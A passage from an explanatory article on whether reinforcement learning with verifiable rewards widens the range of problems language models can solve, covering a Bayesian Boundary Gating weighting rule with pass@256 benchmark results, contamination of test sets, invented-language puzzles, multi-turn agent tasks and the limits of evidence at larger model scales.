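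Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), turns this into a weighting rule. It estimates how much a higher pass rate on each problem would improve pass@16. A group of eight gets a weight of 6.0 if it has no hits, 2.1 if it has one, 0.66 if it has two and 0.19 if it has three. BBG skips groups with four or more hits. The table compares pass@256 for the base model, ordinary REINFORCE and BBG.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
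|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG also improved single-attempt accuracy, for example from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench. Its main benefit is avoiding the losses. The only large gain in pass@256, on AIME 2025, was three problems out of 30.

What a model trains on therefore matters more than how long it trains. Training longer on problems the model already solves tends to narrow the range of problems it can solve, while ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles its base model did poorly on.

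### Memorised problems and unfamiliar tasks

Contamination, the presence of test problems in the pre-training data, can also favour the base model. If that data included a solution, the base model may reproduce it in one of many attempts, which raises its pass@k without any reasoning and leaves the trained model less room to improve. Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether MATH-500 was easy for Qwen2.5-32B or the model had memorised parts of it. The trained model's advantage in valid solutions was especially large on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended.

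The Manufactoria puzzles avoid contamination because Sun and colleagues invented the programming language they use. In one family of puzzles, the base model solved none and the trained model solved nearly all. This is a new practical ability, although the base model's true pass rate may have been above zero.

Trained models also do better than their base models on tasks with many rounds of interaction. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared the two on tasks such as navigating a grid and revising code over several turns. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, across three training algorithms and several base models. This fits the explanation based on chains of steps, since such tasks take many actions and one mistake can make the attempt fail.

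Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a limit on what RLVR can achieve. Larger models are difficult to compare with their base models because developers often keep the base model private or mix RLVR with other training. Yue and colleagues tested Magistral-Medium, which was close to the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025, against the model it was trained from. Magistral-Medium solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems and eight more AIME 2025 problems on a single attempt, but its lead shrank steadily with more attempts. The researchers leave open whether this pattern would hold if developers spent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

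Unreleased models solved open mathematics problems in 2026 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026), but these results don't show how much RLVR contributed.
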